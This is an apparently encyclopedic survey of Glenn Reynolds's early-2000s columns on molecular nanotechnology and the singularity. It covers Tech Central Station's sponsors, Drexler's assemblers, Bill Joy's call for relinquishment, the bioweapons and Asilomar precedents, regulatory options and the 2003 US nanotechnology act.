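# Glenn Reynolds's early 2000s columns on nanotechnology and the singularity

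## Reynolds, Tech Central Station and the ideas he drew on

Glenn Harlan Reynolds is an American law professor and blogger. Between about 2001 and 2006 he wrote opinion columns on nanotechnology and accelerating technological change, most of them for Tech Central Station (TCS), an online magazine about technology and public policy. Their main subject was molecular nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build objects by positioning atoms and molecules under programmed control. In later columns Reynolds turned to the singularity, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described as the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us.

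Reynolds earned his law degree at Yale in 1985 and holds a chair at the University of Tennessee College of Law. He wrote about space law before he took up nanotechnology. In August 2001 he started a blog, Instapundit, as a project for a course on internet law, and it became widely read.

Reynolds was also an ally of the people he wrote about. He sat on the board of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler long led and which promoted molecular nanotechnology. The institute's *Nanowar*, a news item of July 2000, describes him as a Senior Associate, but another of its items from about the same weeks already lists him as a board member. He was still a director in early 2006, according to the institute's *New Reynolds' book covers nanotech & power*. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, described him in early 2004 as a "Drexler ally" and praised his articles on nanotechnology policy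 as thoughtful.

His bylines did not always mention the connection. The author's note in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds 2003) gives his chair, his degrees and the article's earlier version, but omits his Foresight Institute directorship, although part of the article deals with the institute's own safety guidelines. The byline to his Fox News column, *Nanotechnology Research Must Be Supported*, omits it too.

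### Tech Central Station

James K. Glassman, a financial columnist and co-author of the stock-market book *Dow 36,000*, launched TCS in early 2000 with a single sponsor, AT&T. He described it as a cross between a journal of internet opinion and an online think tank. Its politics were libertarian and conservative. By late 2003 it had around 100 columnists and semi-regular contributors. Reynolds wrote a weekly column for it.

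Nicholas Confessore's *Meet the Press* (Washington Monthly, 2003) is the most detailed account of Tech Central Station's (TCS) finances from those years, though a hostile one. It reported that the publisher was DCI Group, a Washington lobbying and public-relations firm that worked mainly for corporations and Republican politicians. Four of the five owners of TCS also owned DCI, the fifth was a senior lobbyist there, and the two businesses shared a suite of offices. Until Confessore asked for comment, the website listed its publisher as "Tech Central Station, L.L.C."; afterwards it listed DCI. Sponsors received banner advertisements for a fee that neither they nor Glassman would disclose. ExxonMobil and Microsoft joined AT&T as sponsors early on. General Motors, Intel, McDonald's, Nasdaq, National Semiconductor, Qualcomm and the drug-industry association PhRMA followed in 2003 or shortly before.

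Confessore called the result "journo-lobbying". His evidence was largely about timing. Glassman had written about the government's antitrust case against Microsoft only once before the company became a sponsor, and then attacked the case in nearly two dozen columns for the site. TCS ran a burst of articles against the Kyoto climate agreement after ExxonMobil became a sponsor. In the month that PhRMA hired DCI to fight a bill allowing drug imports from Canada, TCS announced it would report on a bus trip by Canadian patients seeking treatment in the United States. Canadian subsidiaries of PhRMA's members had helped pay for the trip. Glassman did not deny the slant. He told Confessore, "We're an advocacy group," and said other points of view had plenty of outlets elsewhere.

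Confessore's examples come from telecommunications, antitrust, medicines and climate, and he allowed that most of the site's authors were probably voicing opinions they already held. That was evidently true of Reynolds on nanotechnology. In mid-2000 the Foresight Institute quoted his argument, from an article for the website IntellectualCapital.com, that limits on research could prolong the period of danger. The same sentences appeared in the space magazine *Ad Astra* in early 2001, and his earliest identifiable TCS column on nanotechnology dates from that December. By early 2004 he was using TCS to criticize the nanotechnology industry, even though the site's sponsors included two chipmakers. For this subject, his Foresight directorship is a more relevant interest than the site's sponsorship.

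The magazine became TCS Daily in late 2005, according to *Tech Central Station* on Powerbase, a wiki on lobbying. DCI sold the magazine to its editor, Nick Schulz, in the fall of 2006, according to *DCI Group* on the climate-campaign site DeSmog. DeSmog's *Tech Central Station (TCS, TCS Daily)* cites the magazine's statement that all the sponsorships expired with the sale. DCI therefore published the magazine for nearly the whole run of Reynolds's columns on these subjects.

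### Molecular nanotechnology

In the early 2000s, scientists and engineers used the word "nanotechnology" for two fields. Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, distinguished research that might improve today's world from research that might "utterly remake or even destroy it". The first kind included nanoscale materials science, which by 2004 had produced stain-resistant trousers, sunscreens and some new semiconductors. The second included Drexler's molecular nanotechnology. Reynolds conceded in his 2003 law article that it "barely exists", but expected it to reach the market faster than biotechnology had if research kept up its pace.

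The article includes what he called a beginner's guide, which starts with how people ordinarily make things. Manufacturers work from the top down, casting, sawing or machining a block of raw material into the shape they want. Whether the product is a circuit on a chip or an ocean liner, their tools always handle matter in chunks far larger than a molecule. Molecular nanotechnology would build the product from the bottom up, one atom or molecule at a time.

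Living things already do this. A human body grows from one fertilized cell into a complex arrangement of roughly 75 trillion cells, and no one could build a tree by carving. Reynolds took a short list of the machinery involved from Drexler. Enzymes make and break the bonds that hold molecules together. DNA stores digital instructions, and ribosomes follow them to make proteins, which make up most of the machinery. Huge numbers of cells work in parallel, so these tiny machines can produce something as big as a redwood. Reynolds called this "a kind of 'existence proof'" for nanotechnology because it shows that molecular machines can build large, intricate objects.

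Genetic engineers reprogram that machinery, but they can make only what an organism can handle, using the mechanisms it has. Reynolds compared this to a clothing industry that had to train spiders and silkworms to weave patterns. A loom is a better idea, and its molecular equivalent is Drexler's assembler, a hypothetical programmable machine about the size of a bacterium. It would grab individual atoms with "selectively sticky" arms, press them together until they bonded, and repeat this as programmed. It would not have to be made of protein, and it could work with substances that are poisonous to cells or hard for them to manipulate, such as diamond and heavy metals.

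The idea of placing atoms one by one was older than Drexler's work. Lane and Kalil, in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, trace it to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". Feynman saw nothing in the principles of physics against maneuvering things atom by atom. A chemist could write down a substance, and a physicist could make it by putting the atoms where the chemist said. As a sign of progress Reynolds pointed to IBM researchers who had spelled out the company's logo in xenon atoms. (He credited an atomic force microscope; the instrument was a scanning tunneling microscope.)

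In a footnote, Reynolds quoted Drexler's answer to the objection that building anything useful in this way would be hopelessly slow. An assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, and so could move back and forth about fifty million times as fast. At a given tip speed, the time each stroke takes is proportional to the arm's length, so an arm fifty million times shorter, between ten and twenty nanometers long, would take a fifty-millionth of the time. A million strokes a second would be slow for such an arm, equivalent to about one human arm movement a minute. Some enzymes already process almost a million molecules a second.

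Speed alone is not enough. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and a single assembler placing a million of them a second would need more than a billion years to place them all. Any practical scheme therefore needs enormous numbers of assemblers working in parallel, and the most direct way to get them is to design assemblers that build more assemblers. Reynolds treated self-copying as optional, but the fears about nanotechnology that he spent much of his time answering came largely from that possibility.

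The existence proof is also narrower than Reynolds made it sound. Cells show that molecular machines can build a tree out of biological materials, but not that a machine with arms can build a rocket engine out of diamond, which is the further claim that the chemist Richard Smalley disputed. Reynolds tends to pass over this difference. He wrote in the present tense that nanotechnology "permits" exact control of molecular structure, though no one had made a device that could do this.

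If assemblers did work, he expected "complete control over the physical structure of matter", like the control a word processor gives over text. A user would model a molecule on a screen, supply the raw materials and have the product in minutes. Groups of assemblers could join molecules into computer chips or rocket engines. Devices the size of bacteria might clear arteries, kill cancer cells or repair the damage of aging. He also discussed underwater breathing, ornamental wings and, citing "some experts", the copying of minds.

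### Vinge's singularity

The second idea behind the columns comes from a paper that Vinge, then at San Diego State University, wrote for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

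He saw four ways to get there:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The first three depend heavily on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on hardware's steady improvement over the preceding decades. He thought amplifying human intelligence, through networks and better interfaces, was probably an easier way forward than building a mind from scratch.

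The central step in the argument is a feedback loop. Once something cleverer than people drives progress, progress speeds up and may produce something even cleverer in less time. The statistician I. J. Good called this loop an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Vinge compared it with evolution. Natural selection tests things in the world over generations, while people run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run those experiments much faster would similarly outpace people.

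Forecasting fails at this point because the forecaster is less intelligent than whatever is making the decisions. Vinge distinguished a merely fast mind, which he called weakly superhuman, from a strongly superhuman mind, which is of a different order. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. People trying to predict what a strongly superhuman mind would do are in the dog's position. He reported that science-fiction writers, whose job is to extrapolate, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". The outline for a later lecture, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), makes the milder claim that what comes after is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than the results of earlier technical advances.

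Vinge did not regard the singularity as certain. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had estimated that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the computers of the time might fall short by a factor of ten billion, and hardware progress might level off before a singularity could occur. But Vinge thought that if the singularity could happen, it would, because the economic and military advantages of automation were so great that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. Reynolds later applied the same reasoning to nanotechnology.

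One can accept either idea without the other, though enthusiasts often held both. Vinge admired Drexler's account of how far technical improvement might go, but rejected his view that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. He also insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By that definition, a world full of assemblers but still run by ordinary people would not have reached a singularity. Reynolds took up the singularity in 2005, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book on it.

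### The columns and related pieces

The original TCS columns are hard to find and survive mostly in excerpts that other people copied. The Foresight Institute excerpted a column from early December 2001 and another from three weeks later. Two more columns, without titles or dates, appear in Foresight Institute items from around December 2003. The column on that year's nanotechnology bill is excerpted at length on the journalist Howard Lovy's blog, NanoBot (2003), and more briefly in the Foresight Institute's *Glenn Reynolds on new nanotech bill*. Wes DuCharme's *Business Relinquishment*, a post on the institute's site, preserves a column's title, web address and a few lines.

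The weakest evidence of a column is in NanoBot (2004), where Lovy reproduced another blogger's remark that Reynolds feared a public-relations disaster for the industry. The remark may refer to a separate column or to the one DuCharme had read in January. Nearly all these excerpts come from people who sympathized with Reynolds, and they contain more of his conclusions than his reasoning. His reasoning is easier to follow in the complete texts: the law article, the Fox News column and *Wait a Nano-Second…* (Reynolds and Kopel, 2000), which Dave Kopel keeps on his website.

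| Date | Piece | Outlet | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| About June 2000 | Reply to Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research (title unknown) | IntellectualCapital.com | Excerpt |
| 5 July 2000 | "Wait a Nano-Second…", with Dave Kopel | National Review Online | Full text |
| January/February 2001 | "Space, Nanotechnology and Techno-Worries" | *Ad Astra* | Excerpt |
| 6 December 2001 | "Don't Be Afraid. Don't Be Very Afraid" | TCS | Excerpt |
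| 27 December 2001 | "Preventing Nanoterror Now" | TCS | Excerpt |
| Undated, after August 2001 | "Nanotechnology Research Must Be Supported" | Fox News | Full text |
| 2002 | *Forward to the Future*, an earlier version of the law article | Pacific Research Institute | Citation in the 2003 article |
| Fall 2003 | "Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy: Three Futures" | *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* | Full text |
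| By 26 November 2003 | Column on the nanotechnology bill (title unknown) | TCS | Two excerpts |
| About December 2003 | Report on an Environmental Protection Agency meeting (title unknown) | TCS | Excerpt |
| About December 2003 | Column on current research and the industry's reticence (title unknown) | TCS | Excerpt |
| 28 January 2004 | "A Tale of Two Nanotechs" | TCS | Title and short quotation |
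| By 30 April 2004 | Column on the industry's public relations (title unknown; possibly the January column) | TCS | Second-hand mention |
| 7 March 2006 | *An Army of Davids*, with a chapter on nanotechnology | Book | Published book |

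## The case against giving up dangerous technologies

### Joy's proposal

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, started the argument that occupied Reynolds for the next several years. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine Wired, Joy (2000) proposed that people give up research into technologies too dangerous to have. He called this relinquishment and had genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in mind.

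Joy had enjoyed reading Drexler in the 1980s, but physicists later convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronic circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy now thought the breakthrough to assemblers would probably come within twenty years.

Joy argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely held information, and that biological and chemical weapons programs had tended to be large. The new technologies would require only knowledge, not big facilities or rare materials, so a small group or even one person could do damage that had once taken a state. Unlike bombs, which explode only once, the products might also copy themselves. Joy thought destructive uses of nanotechnology were far easier to create than constructive ones. Attackers would not have to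 be suicidal, because they could build a device to affect only one region or one genetically distinct group of people.

Drexler had proposed an "active shield", a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy objected that nothing could stop such a shield from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself. More generally, he thought these technologies were too powerful to shield against in the time available. He concluded that the remaining option was to limit their development "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

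Joy cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. In his account, the Americans had realized that such weapons took enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country was safer not making them at all. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 made this restraint a treaty obligation.

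Joy acknowledged that enforcement would be hard. Because commercial and military work in these fields overlap, inspectors would need unprecedented access to companies, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

### The biological weapons record

In July 2000, Reynolds and Dave Kopel replied to Joy by arguing that his own precedent, the biological weapons convention, counted against him. Drawing on Ed Regis's history of germ warfare, *The Biology of Doom*, they wrote that before the convention the American and Soviet programs ran more or less in tandem and neither government gave them much priority. Afterwards the Soviet Union set up a new organization, Biopreparat, expanded its stocks of anthrax and tularemia, and bred smallpox for use as a weapon.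 Several smaller countries, most of them signatories, also stepped up their work.

Their explanation was about incentives. When one side gives up a weapon, the other can gain a decisive advantage by keeping it, so a ban makes cheating more valuable. Nanotechnology research, they added, needs only small budgets and facilities that are hard to spot. They concluded that relinquishment would cost the world the benefits of nanotechnology and would probably speed up work on its destructive forms, with terrorists having the strongest incentive of all. (The article also took a swipe at Sun over the Microsoft antitrust case. The Foresight Institute passed on Reynolds's statement that he had not written that part.)

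According to a Technology Review account quoted in *Bioweapons Getting Simple, Cheap?* (2006), a post on Military.com, the Soviet program began in the 1970s and was creating new "designer pathogens" by the 1980s. These dates are consistent with the claim that the treaty caused the expansion, but they do not prove it, since Soviet leaders might have wanted such weapons anyway. The convention was also not quite the kind of ban that Joy proposed. It had no inspection system, and it did not prohibit research, as the bioweapons specialist Barbara Hatch Rosenberg pointed out in *Bioweapons Spread* (2006). The Soviet case is therefore good evidence that a state will cheat on an unverified treaty, but weaker evidence about the intrusive inspections that Joy had in mind. However, he had not shown that any government would accept such inspections.

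Reynolds and Kopel's ending also supports Joy's position more than they acknowledged. They noted that the major powers never used their germ weapons, and accepted Regis's explanation that political and cultural restraints had outweighed technical capability. If so, a public renunciation may be useful even when some governments break it, because it strengthens the taboo. The Foresight Institute's safety guidelines, which Reynolds helped write, suggest that "moral repugnance" may have slowed the development and use of biological weapons.

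In *Environmental Regulation of Nanotechnology*, an article for environmental lawyers, Reynolds (2001) reported that participants in a 1999 Foresight workshop had agreed that renouncing nanotechnology was impossible. They thought that the conceptual work was largely done, that the remaining engineering needed no large or specialized plant, and that suppression would only move the research to rogue nations. Joy had admitted much of this, writing that ideas, unlike uranium, can be freely copied and cannot be put back in a box. But he concluded that people had to act before the ideas were out.

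### The window of vulnerability

The argument that Reynolds published in *Ad Astra* in early 2001 does not depend on anyone cheating. The Foresight Institute's *Finding a rational approach to nanotech opportunities and dangers* preserves an excerpt, in which he suggests that the problem may be too little technology rather than too much. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. In the early days of nanotechnology, dangerous uses may have an advantage over defenses.
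2. Once the technology matures, people will probably be able to contain the dangerous uses.
3. Limits of the kind Joy proposed may hold back constructive technologies, including defenses.
4. Such limits may therefore lengthen the "window of vulnerability", the period in which the technology can do harm but the defenses do not yet exist.

The third step is the weak one, because the effect of limits depends on whom they slow down. Suppose that at full speed a weapon would arrive in year 10 and a defense in year 15, leaving five years without a defense. A rule that delays both by five years moves this window without lengthening it. A rule that halves the pace of all research puts the weapon in year 20 and the defense in year 30, which doubles the window, as Reynolds feared, but also opens it ten years later. Limits are clearly harmful if they bind only the defenders, so that the weapon still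 arrives in year 10 and the defense slips to year 20. That result depends on Reynolds's other argument, that bans restrain only the law-abiding. If attackers mostly borrow from open research, limits on that research would slow them too.

Doubling the pace of research would shorten the window to two and a half years, but the weapon would arrive sooner, in year 5. Whether that is better depends partly on how people would have used the lost time. Treaties, police cooperation and safety rules do not necessarily develop faster when research does.

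The second step is the assumption that defenders will eventually catch up with attackers. Reynolds supported it with an analogy to computer viruses. In November 2001 he told a trade journalist that "the best defense against nanotech misuse is good nanotechnology", just as private companies had produced tools against viruses (Carroll 2001, *Nanotech's Dark Side Debated in the Aftershock of Sept. 11*). Joy, who had spent much of his career on computer networks, had already explained why he did not find that reassuring. Self-copying software at worst disables a machine or a network, he wrote, while self-copying machines could do great damage in the physical world. Antivirus companies also tend to respond after an attack has begun, which is tolerable for computers but not for a device that can destroy the biosphere. If defenders never catch up, the period of vulnerability never ends, and faster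 research only makes it begin earlier.

In his 2001 article, Reynolds wrote that the most extreme case, gray goo (the runaway conversion of the world into copies of a machine), could come about only deliberately, not by accident. He also thought it would be a long time, if ever, before anyone could design a nanodevice as lethal as smallpox. He expected existing diseases, and governments' efforts to make them worse, to cause most of the trouble in the coming decades. If so, less is at stake during the window of vulnerability, and the case for hurrying to close it is weaker.

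### The columns of December 2001

After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, deliberate misuse became a more pressing question. Reynolds told Carroll that Osama bin Laden would certainly use nanoweapons if he had them. He also thought it too late to turn back: "The genie's not just out of the bottle. The bottle's broken."

In the surviving excerpt of his TCS column "Don't Be Afraid. Don't Be Very Afraid" (6 December 2001), Reynolds no longer relied on better technology alone. He wrote that the best defense against abuse was a combination of reasonable regulation, governments willing to police terrorists and other governments, and a world order that discouraged such acts. He admitted that the world was "quite a distance" from these conditions but thought it had at least a couple of decades to reach them.

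This position was more cautious than the one in *Ad Astra*, and it is hard to reconcile with the window argument. If safety depends on institutions that will take twenty years to build, then research that arrives early is a problem, and a delay might be useful. Reynolds could avoid the conflict because he believed that no one could bring about a delay. The argument against relinquishment then depends much more on its being unworkable than on slower research being more dangerous.

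Three weeks later, in "Preventing Nanoterror Now", he suggested a way to use the time. According to the Foresight Institute's *Brainstorming to prevent nanotech-based terrorism*, which excerpts the column, he wanted policymakers to bring together technical experts, science-fiction writers, terrorism specialists and people who had studied nanotechnology's social effects. They would think up possible threats and then ways to prevent them. Members of the public could add suggestions through web forums, and experts would pick the best of the thousands of ideas he imagined would result.

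An open list of ways to attack people could help attackers. The excerpt does not address this problem, but Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who had done early work on encryption, gave Carroll the usual reply from computer security, that pretending "the bad guys" will not notice a hole is self-defeating. That reply is persuasive when defenders can patch the hole quickly, but by definition they cannot do so during a window of vulnerability.

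### The Asilomar precedent

Reynolds turned from weapons to biotechnology to show that research can go ahead safely. In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg planned experiments with tumor viruses and the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and other scientists feared that they might produce an infectious cancer. Berg agreed to wait. Reynolds described what followed in his 2003 law article. More than 100 scientists discussed the risks at a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1973. In 1974, a group of them publicly called for a moratorium on experiments that might create deadly bacteria or viruses. Researchers generally observed it until a second Asilomar meeting produced detailed guidelines in 1975. The next year, these guidelines became federal rules for research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH later relaxed the rules, but many private companies still chose to submit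 their work for review.

Reynolds put this history to popular use in his Fox News column, "Nanotechnology Research Must Be Supported". The column carries no date, but it answers environmentalists' calls for a moratorium on nanotechnology, which Reynolds also discussed in the fall of 2003, so it probably dates from 2002 or 2003. He argued that scientists had found out that the early fears about recombinant DNA were exaggerated only by doing more research. Experiments at Cold Spring Harbor in 1977, for example, showed that bacteria could not fully "read" DNA from higher animals. A long moratorium would have prevented that discovery, and with it improved insulin, safer vaccines and the tools that identified HIV. The biologist Matthew Meselson had said at the time, before anyone knew of AIDS, that medicine would need such tools for "forthcoming catastrophes". (Joy's essay cites Meselson as well,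 on the danger of biological weapons.)

"Research and Risks", a TCS column of 31 July 2002, covered similar topics. It is known here only from a footnote in the law article, where Reynolds cites it for a discussion of early critics' fears that had not come true. He also recalls there a mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who worried about "Frankenstein-type microbes" coming out of the sewers.

Asilomar supports Reynolds's case better than the germ-weapons treaty supported either side's, but it does not show that a pause is useless. The scientists voluntarily agreed to a small, temporary relinquishment, and they kept to it, stopping certain experiments while they worked out what was safe. Reynolds partly conceded this point in 2003, when he acknowledged that a moratorium on specific aspects of nanotechnology might one day be appropriate.

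The Asilomar precedent also concerns accidents. Scientists who follow a shared code can keep a dangerous organism in the laboratory, but the code cannot stop someone who wants to release it. Reynolds wrote in the law article that the real problem with nanotechnology was "not accident, but abuse", which the Asilomar rules barely addressed. The organisms turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared, so the rules were never tested against the kind of danger nanotechnology might pose.

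### Three ways to regulate

The 2003 law article is Reynolds's fullest treatment of the question. He compared prohibition, restriction to the military, and modest regulation combined with open civilian research. (He set aside a policy of no special regulation as politically unlikely, whatever its merits.)

A ban, he argued, would fail for four reasons:

- **Definition.** A ban on assemblers alone would leave nearly all the preparatory research legal and drive only the last steps underground. A broad ban would take in chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology.
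- **Concealment.** Researchers used computers and microscopes that laboratories often built themselves. Inspectors would have no enrichment plants or unusual chemicals to look for.
- **Bureaucracy.** Officials would have to approve any work close to the forbidden area in advance, which would slow legitimate research without stopping the hidden kind.
- **Perfection.** A ban that stopped 99.999 percent of research could still leave a few rogue states with a monopoly on a powerful technology, and everyone else without countermeasures.

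The argument from perfection is the most important of these and the most overstated. It assumes that a few hidden projects would succeed about as well as a worldwide open effort. Small, isolated teams without suppliers, published results or trained recruits usually progress more slowly, and a delay of decades would have some value. Reynolds's argument about concealment is stronger, at least for the early stages. He accepted that telltale equipment would appear as the technology advanced, but thought a ban would by then come too late to be credible.

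Reynolds gave less attention to Joy's fear of superintelligent machines. He observed that the people who run the world did not get there by being clever, so intelligence may have little to do with domination. But this compares people of roughly similar ability, so it has little bearing on Joy's worry about competition from something far more capable.

Restricting the research to the military had an obvious appeal for governments, since nanotechnology might give its owner the kind of supremacy that steamships and repeating rifles had once given the Western powers. Reynolds argued against it by drawing on the Atomic Energy Act, under which some information was "born classified", or secret from the moment anyone thought of it. In 1953 a scientist who had worked on the wartime bomb wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission to ask for an approved safe to store calculations he had since done on his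 own. Because he had no security clearance, he could not lawfully produce or possess the results, and the commission considered him impossible to clear.

Reynolds thought such a system would be even harder to run for nanotechnology, because the knowledge was more widespread and experiments were easier. He also thought secret military projects would produce less reliable devices, since fewer outsiders would find the faults. He objected on political grounds that a military monopoly would give Pentagon officials control of cures for cancer and old age, which they could offer to supporters as favors.

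That left modest regulation. In the laboratory, the government would require containment and ensure that self-copying devices could not reproduce in the wild, for instance by making them depend on materials not found in nature. Outside the laboratory, the options Reynolds discussed were licenses for people who work with the riskiest devices, export controls, professional ethics, and safety features built into the designs, such as encrypted instructions and a limit on the number of generations. He expected determined offenders to get around licenses. He had most hope for professional ethics, because colleagues notice misconduct that officials would miss, but he said that ethics alone would not be enough.

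He also warned against strict rules, borrowing from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Very demanding laws can lead regulators to do less. For example, the federal workplace-safety agency, required to regulate toxic substances strictly, had controlled only ten of them. Tough standards for new cars can also keep dirtier old ones on the road.

Reynolds's working model was the Foresight Guidelines, which grew out of the 1999 workshop in Monterey, California. Under the guidelines, artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment, and designs should make replicating systems traceable. Companies that comply might pay less for insurance. Reynolds described the participants as very diverse, but the twelve people named in the guidelines include Drexler, Foresight's president Christine Peterson, Merkle and Reynolds himself. Their agreement that a ban was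 impossible is therefore weak evidence for that view.

Joy contributed to the guidelines too. According to the version Reynolds appended to his 2001 article, Joy attended a discussion of the draft in May 2000, a month after Joy's own essay came out. He made several constructive suggestions, including that developers be required to carry insurance. The two men therefore disagreed less about practical measures than the columns imply. Both wanted professional codes and safeguards against self-copying machines, but they disagreed about whether there is some knowledge people should not seek.

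### Diffusion against monopoly

Reynolds later went further, arguing that nanotechnology would be safer if it were widely spread than if a government monopolized it. His example was a neighborhood whose guns and SUVs would be a match for a Roman legion. Ordinary people now have that much power, but they do not conquer their neighbors. The most natural reading is that they refrain because their neighbors have the same power.

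The claim extends his earlier worry about Pentagon control, but it conflicts with other things he had supported. In December 2001 he wanted governments to police abuses. The Foresight Guidelines would give molecular manufacturing capability, whenever possible, only to "responsible actors" who had agreed to follow them. They leave the finished products unrestricted unless those threaten global security. This partly resolves the conflict, because people could have the goods without the machines that can make anything, but it differs from a world in which most people own assemblers.

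The example itself supports the more cautious view. Neighborhoods with guns and SUVs are mostly peaceful, but they also have police, courts and a national army far stronger than any neighborhood. Guns also do not copy themselves, and a person who misuses one can kill a number of people before others intervene, whereas Joy worried about weapons that would let a single "extreme individual" harm millions. Spreading power evenly works well when attackers and defenders are about equally strong and victims or their allies survive to respond, but neither condition holds during the window of vulnerability.

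### The bioweapons column of 2006

Mark Williams's *The Knowledge* (Technology Review, March 2006) warned that advances in biotechnology could let wrongdoers manipulate life processes and even human behavior. It opened with Serguei Popov, who had spent nearly two decades engineering biological weapons for the Soviet Union. Reynolds responded in TCS Daily. The Foresight Institute's *Biowarfare & Bioterror* quotes one sentence of his column: "We've never seen a technological revolution that somebody didn't try to weaponize." The institute added in its own summary that terrorists could now use biotechnology fairly easily and that an effective defense was at least a decade away even with a crash program, so nanotechnologists should design their defenses well in advance.

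If that summary was right, biotechnology had produced the window Reynolds had warned of, under the light regulation and open research he recommended as a model. He had seen part of the problem in 2003, when he noted that scientists could already synthesize viruses in ordinary laboratories with off-the-shelf equipment, and that this danger was perhaps more immediate than nanotechnology's. Popov's career also gives some support to Joy's fear that weapons that took a state great effort to create would later be easy for others to copy.

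The threat itself was in dispute, however. *Technology Review* had commissioned a rebuttal from Allison Macfarlane, a security researcher at MIT. In *Assessing the Threat* (2006), she wrote that "we do not really know" whether the dangers were real. Even terrorists who created a new pathogen might not be able to turn it into a usable weapon.

Jay Manifold, an admirer of Reynolds, criticized him for ignoring that side. In his Chicago Boyz post *Bioweapons, Unk-Unks, and Delayed Gratification*, Manifold counted 13 blog links to the alarming article and only one to the rebuttal, and suspected that Reynolds's concern had helped cause the imbalance. He complained that Reynolds did not seem to get beyond saying that the prospect was scary and that somebody should act. Manifold wanted a proper risk assessment, and began one by sorting attacks according to how many people they would kill and how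 quickly. He put germ weapons in the class that could kill millions but would take weeks or months to do it.

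## The dispute over the 2003 nanotechnology law

Reynolds preferred open civilian research, which depended on governments taking molecular nanotechnology seriously enough to study it. In late 2003 the US Congress nearly ordered such a study, then decided against it. On 3 December, President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorized $3.7 billion over four years, according to *The Environmental Regulatory Implications of Nanotechnology*. The money was for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a program of nearly 20 federal agencies. Government Executive's *Nanotechnology bill called 'historic'* (2003) put the program's funding at $849 million, 9.8 percent more than in fiscal 2003. The Act also provided for research centers, work on social concerns and regular outside reviews.

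### From molecular manufacturing to self-assembly

The House of Representatives had wanted experts to examine Drexler's ideas, which he now called "molecular manufacturing". That study would have covered the main scientific and technical barriers and the likely timing, according to Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, one of the critics of the final law whose comments Rawstern (2003) collected in *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*. The final law instead told the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to carry out a one-time study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was a workable way to make molecular-scale materials and devices.

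"Self-assembly" and "molecular manufacturing" sound alike but refer to different processes. In self-assembly, molecules move about, usually in a liquid, and settle into an ordered structure because their shapes and attractions fit together. In molecular manufacturing, a programmed machine would place each reactive molecule at a chosen spot and make it bond there. If it worked, molecular manufacturing could follow a much wider range of designs than self-assembly, which can produce only the arrangements that the ingredients naturally fall into.

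Self-assembly also already worked, and researchers had used it to make a transistor with DNA, for example. Paul Holister, who edited the newsletter *TNT Weekly*, compared the new clause to a study of whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. He found it odd that Congress took the risk of self-copying robots getting loose seriously in the same bill, but would not ask whether anyone could build the basic machinery.

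For a few days the bill's wording misled even Drexler's allies. Tim Kyger, the Foresight Institute's Washington representative, was pleased with the Senate's compromise bill because he thought it included the study his organization wanted. Lovy thought so too, but retracted the claim on NanoBot on 24 November. The next day he quoted a newsletter in which the NanoBusiness Alliance, the industry's trade association, noted with satisfaction that the bill did not include "an elaborate feasibility study of Drexler style molecular manufacturing".

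Reynolds's column on the bill, "Give Thanks for Small Victories", came out at about the same time. He called the law a victory for the responsible development of molecular nanotechnology, though only "a nano-victory", in words quoted by the Foresight Institute. He did not know where the phrase "molecular self-assembly" had come from. In the passage that NanoBot preserves, he guessed that it meant self-replicating systems, though he noted that self-assembly is not really self-replication. He wrote that the clause, taken literally, was like ordering a study of whether integrated circuits are feasible. He expected officials to interpret it more broadly, and thought that if they did not, it might be an early sign that they were not serious about true molecular manufacturing.

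### The NanoBusiness Alliance's reasons

The wording was deliberate. Lovy published an account by Nathan Tinker, the Alliance's executive vice president, in Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (January 2004). Tinker said that Alliance leaders had gone to Senator John McCain's staff the previous fall to complain about the House's study of molecular manufacturing and "self-replicating nanoscale machines". They argued that the government should concentrate on technologies with a demonstrable market within about fifteen years. Tinker had heard that the study would cost $5 million, and he thought it would produce little more than a compilation of Drexler's writings and Foresight's conference papers.

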